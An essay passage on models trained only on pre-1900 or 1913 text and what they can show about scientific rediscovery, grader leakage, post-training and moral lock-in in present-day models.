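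Physics looks like a better test, because with the right cutoff, a model's training text includes the puzzles that led to relativity and quantum theory but not the solutions. Michael Hla built versions of GPT-1900 for this purpose, but GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe) was trained on extra physics texts from up to 1905. Max Planck introduced the quantum of energy in 1900, so those texts may contain the idea that the models built on Instruct v3 (Safe) were supposed to find. Hla also made a stricter series, whose general and physics texts both stop before 1900, according to Hugging Face.

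The last stage of that series is reinforcement learning aimed at discovery, which requires a grader. A grader with access to the modern answer can steer the model toward it through thousands of small rewards, even if the training text contains no modern sentences. To rule this out, a researcher could reward the model for rediscovering some results and then test it on different ones.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) tried something similar with astronomy. Its small model, with 110 million weights, sometimes wrote that the Earth moves, although its astronomical texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe. These sentences were probably accidents. Explicitly Earth-centred statements were also rare, at 3.3% of outputs, and fell to 1.9% after further training on Earth-centred astronomy, whereas a model that understood these texts would have made such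 statements more often. The paper does not conclude that a model can reason its way to a Sun-centred system. With models this weak, a surprising statement, including a moral opinion, is more likely to be an accident than a discovery.

### From a 1913 model to a present-day one

Historical models illustrate the worry about lock-in. A model trained on text from 1913 can generate arguments for views that most people now find appalling, and nothing in its training marks those views as mistakes. Present-day models learn by the same method from present-day text, so presumably they too reproduce moral errors that nobody has yet noticed.

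The conclusion is plausible, but historical models support it less than the analogy suggests. TypewriterLM and talkie are small and mostly continue text. A present-day commercial model goes through much more post-training, and its default answers depend on that as well as on the text it was trained on. This stage seems to be growing more important. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) compared models before and after post-training on how closely they reproduce people's behaviour in experiments. Newer Qwen base models came closer to people than older ones, but post-training also reduced this similarity by more, from an average standardised difference of 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

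So a historical base model is a poor guide to a modern chatbot's default opinions. Post-training doesn't free a chatbot from its era, though, because it brings in the judgements of present-day companies and raters, who have their own blind spots. If bishops and professors in 1913 had rated the answers of a model from that year, it would still have reflected the values of its era. Experiments by Tice and colleagues also suggest that pretraining still matters after millions of tuning examples, at least in models of moderate size.

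The stronger objection is that models can reason. A present-day model can set out the arguments on both sides of a moral question, identify a conflict between two of its principles, and change its answer. Perhaps a model that reasons well can favor the better arguments in its training text over the more common ones. The necessary arguments were often available in 1913. John Stuart Mill had written against the subjection of women, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he observed that people in every age have held opinions that later generations found false and even absurd.

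No existing historical model reasons well enough to test this, but a larger one might. Developers often teach models to reason using problems with checkable answers, and old textbooks contain many such problems in arithmetic and geometry. A researcher could train a historical model to reason on those problems alone, which would add very few modern values, and ask it about votes for women before and after the training. If its answers moved towards Mill's view, and away from the majority view on other questions where later generations changed their minds, we would have some reason to expect reasoning to correct errors in present-day models too. If it only produced longer defences of the majority view, the worry about lock-in would be more serious.

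Researchers know which answers to hope for from a historical model, but nobody can mark a present-day model's opinions by the standards of 2130. Historical models could therefore help test methods for flagging doubtful moral views. One such method might look for the views that a model defends with the weakest or least consistent reasons. Applied to a 1913 model, without using any later knowledge, it should flag the exclusion of women from voting more often than the prohibition of theft. A method that failed this test would not deserve much trust on present-day questions. Even a method that passed might have been tuned, deliberately or not, to errors people already know about, so its inventor should fix the procedure on some moral questions and test it on others.
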